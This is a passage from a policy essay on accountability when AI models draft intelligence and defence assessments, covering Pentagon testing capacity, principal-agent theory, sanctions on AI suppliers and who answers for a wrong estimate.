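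An official who wants to politicize human analysts' work usually has to pressure several people, any of whom can remember it, resist it or complain to the ombuds. Changing an AI model's instruction affects every answer, and the ombuds will get no complaint from the model. But the text of the instruction can prove exactly what someone did, which a hint in a meeting rarely can. This protection works only if the agency keeps every version of the instruction and someone outside the official's control can read them.

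### Whether the Pentagon can check what it buys

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that the Pentagon cannot independently verify what its AI suppliers deliver. It relies on benchmarks the suppliers provide. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of its main operational testing office roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. In the latest public test of the Maven targeting system, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and nobody outside the programme can say whether that gap has closed.

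A presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires the military to deploy new models within about a month. A Pentagon official boasted that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

The court record complicates this criticism. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. They compare the model's answers with earlier results and with human responses. This account comes from an Anthropic executive, who had a reason to make the testing sound thorough, but the government used it in its own arguments.

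Both descriptions could be accurate. The department could test every model itself and still have too few people to do it well, especially since the number of approved suppliers for its most secret networks grew from one to eight in May. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, so he might be expected to find the safeguards inadequate. But the staff cuts are still hard to reconcile with a promise to test more models faster.

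### Sanctions that work on people and firms

Principal-agent theory is about how someone who delegates a task (the principal) can control a delegate who knows more (the agent). The principal can choose agents carefully, watch their results, and reward or punish them. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) apply this theory to public administration in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The standard version assumes that agents may neglect the task out of self-interest. They write that an AI system has no intentions, but that its output can still depart from what the principal wants because of biased training data or a badly defined objective.

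Punishment makes an analyst careful because she can foresee it. Suppose that checking a source takes her two days, and that an error would cost her the equivalent of 200 days' pay. If skipping the check means a 5% chance of an error that others trace to her, the expected loss is ten days' pay, so checking is worthwhile. If an AI system wrote the draft and nobody can tell whose error it was, the chance of blame might fall to 0.5%. The expected loss is then one day's pay, and checking no longer pays. (The numbers are invented, and many analysts check their sources out of professional pride.)

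Companies respond to sanctions too. Anthropic feared that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But a sanction encourages whatever behaviour avoids it. If Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic for criticism rather than bad work, and other suppliers may decide to object less. The June memorandum also requires the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that limit how it uses their technology. A leader who wants candid advisers should worry about that, because Anthropic's objection included a warning that its model was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

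Threats have no such effect on a model. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, which may prevent the next error, but the possibility of withdrawal did not make the model more careful with the missile file. Training does use scores that work somewhat like rewards, but it ends before the model reads the file, so any carefulness has to be there already.

Wuttke and colleagues also warn that delegation to AI becomes harder to reverse as governments lose their own expertise. The Anthropic dispute offers mixed evidence for this. Pentagon officials say nearly all the military systems that used Claude have switched to other companies' models. Yet the National Security Agency still uses Anthropic's Mythos model on an "experimental" basis, and one former official said giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". The Pentagon was also replacing one AI model with another, and going back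 to human analysts would be much harder for an agency that no longer employed enough of them.

### Who answers for a wrong estimate

Suppose the president imposes sanctions because of an AI-drafted estimate that a missile test was likely, and the vehicles later turn out to have been on a routine exercise. The analyst who approved the draft can fairly be held responsible for what she could have checked, such as a misquoted intercept or the failure to consider an exercise. The head of the agency chose the system and decided how much testing it needed and how much time reviewers had. The president chose to act, and perhaps set the deadline.

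The developer's part in a mistake is the hardest to establish. When its model runs on the Pentagon's networks, Anthropic knows how it trained the model but cannot see the questions or the secret reports. The agency can see those, but not how training shaped the answer. Neither side has all the evidence it would need to explain the mistake, which is a practical consequence of the double black box that Deeks describes. An inquiry could combine their evidence if Anthropic staff had clearances and the contract required them to help.

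Without such an inquiry, people may blame whoever was nearest to the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An analyst with 48 minutes to review a paper could easily become one.

Holders of the continuity view reply that officials still sign the assessments. John McCone was responsible for estimates he had not researched, and an airline is responsible for accidents in aircraft it did not build. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the body producing an assessment remains responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of the AI methods it uses. The older arrangement did not guarantee consequences either, since George Tenet received a medal after the mistaken Iraq estimate.

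The reply is right that a government can assign formal responsibility to anyone. But a signature makes advice more reliable only if the signer can do something about the errors. An agency head can refuse to use a system that has not passed independent tests, so it makes sense to hold the agency head responsible for that choice. An analyst can't test the model, but she can read the sources. If she had to record which reports she had read and which conclusions she had taken from the system, investigators looking into the missile estimate would at least know what to ask her and what to ask the people who bought the software.
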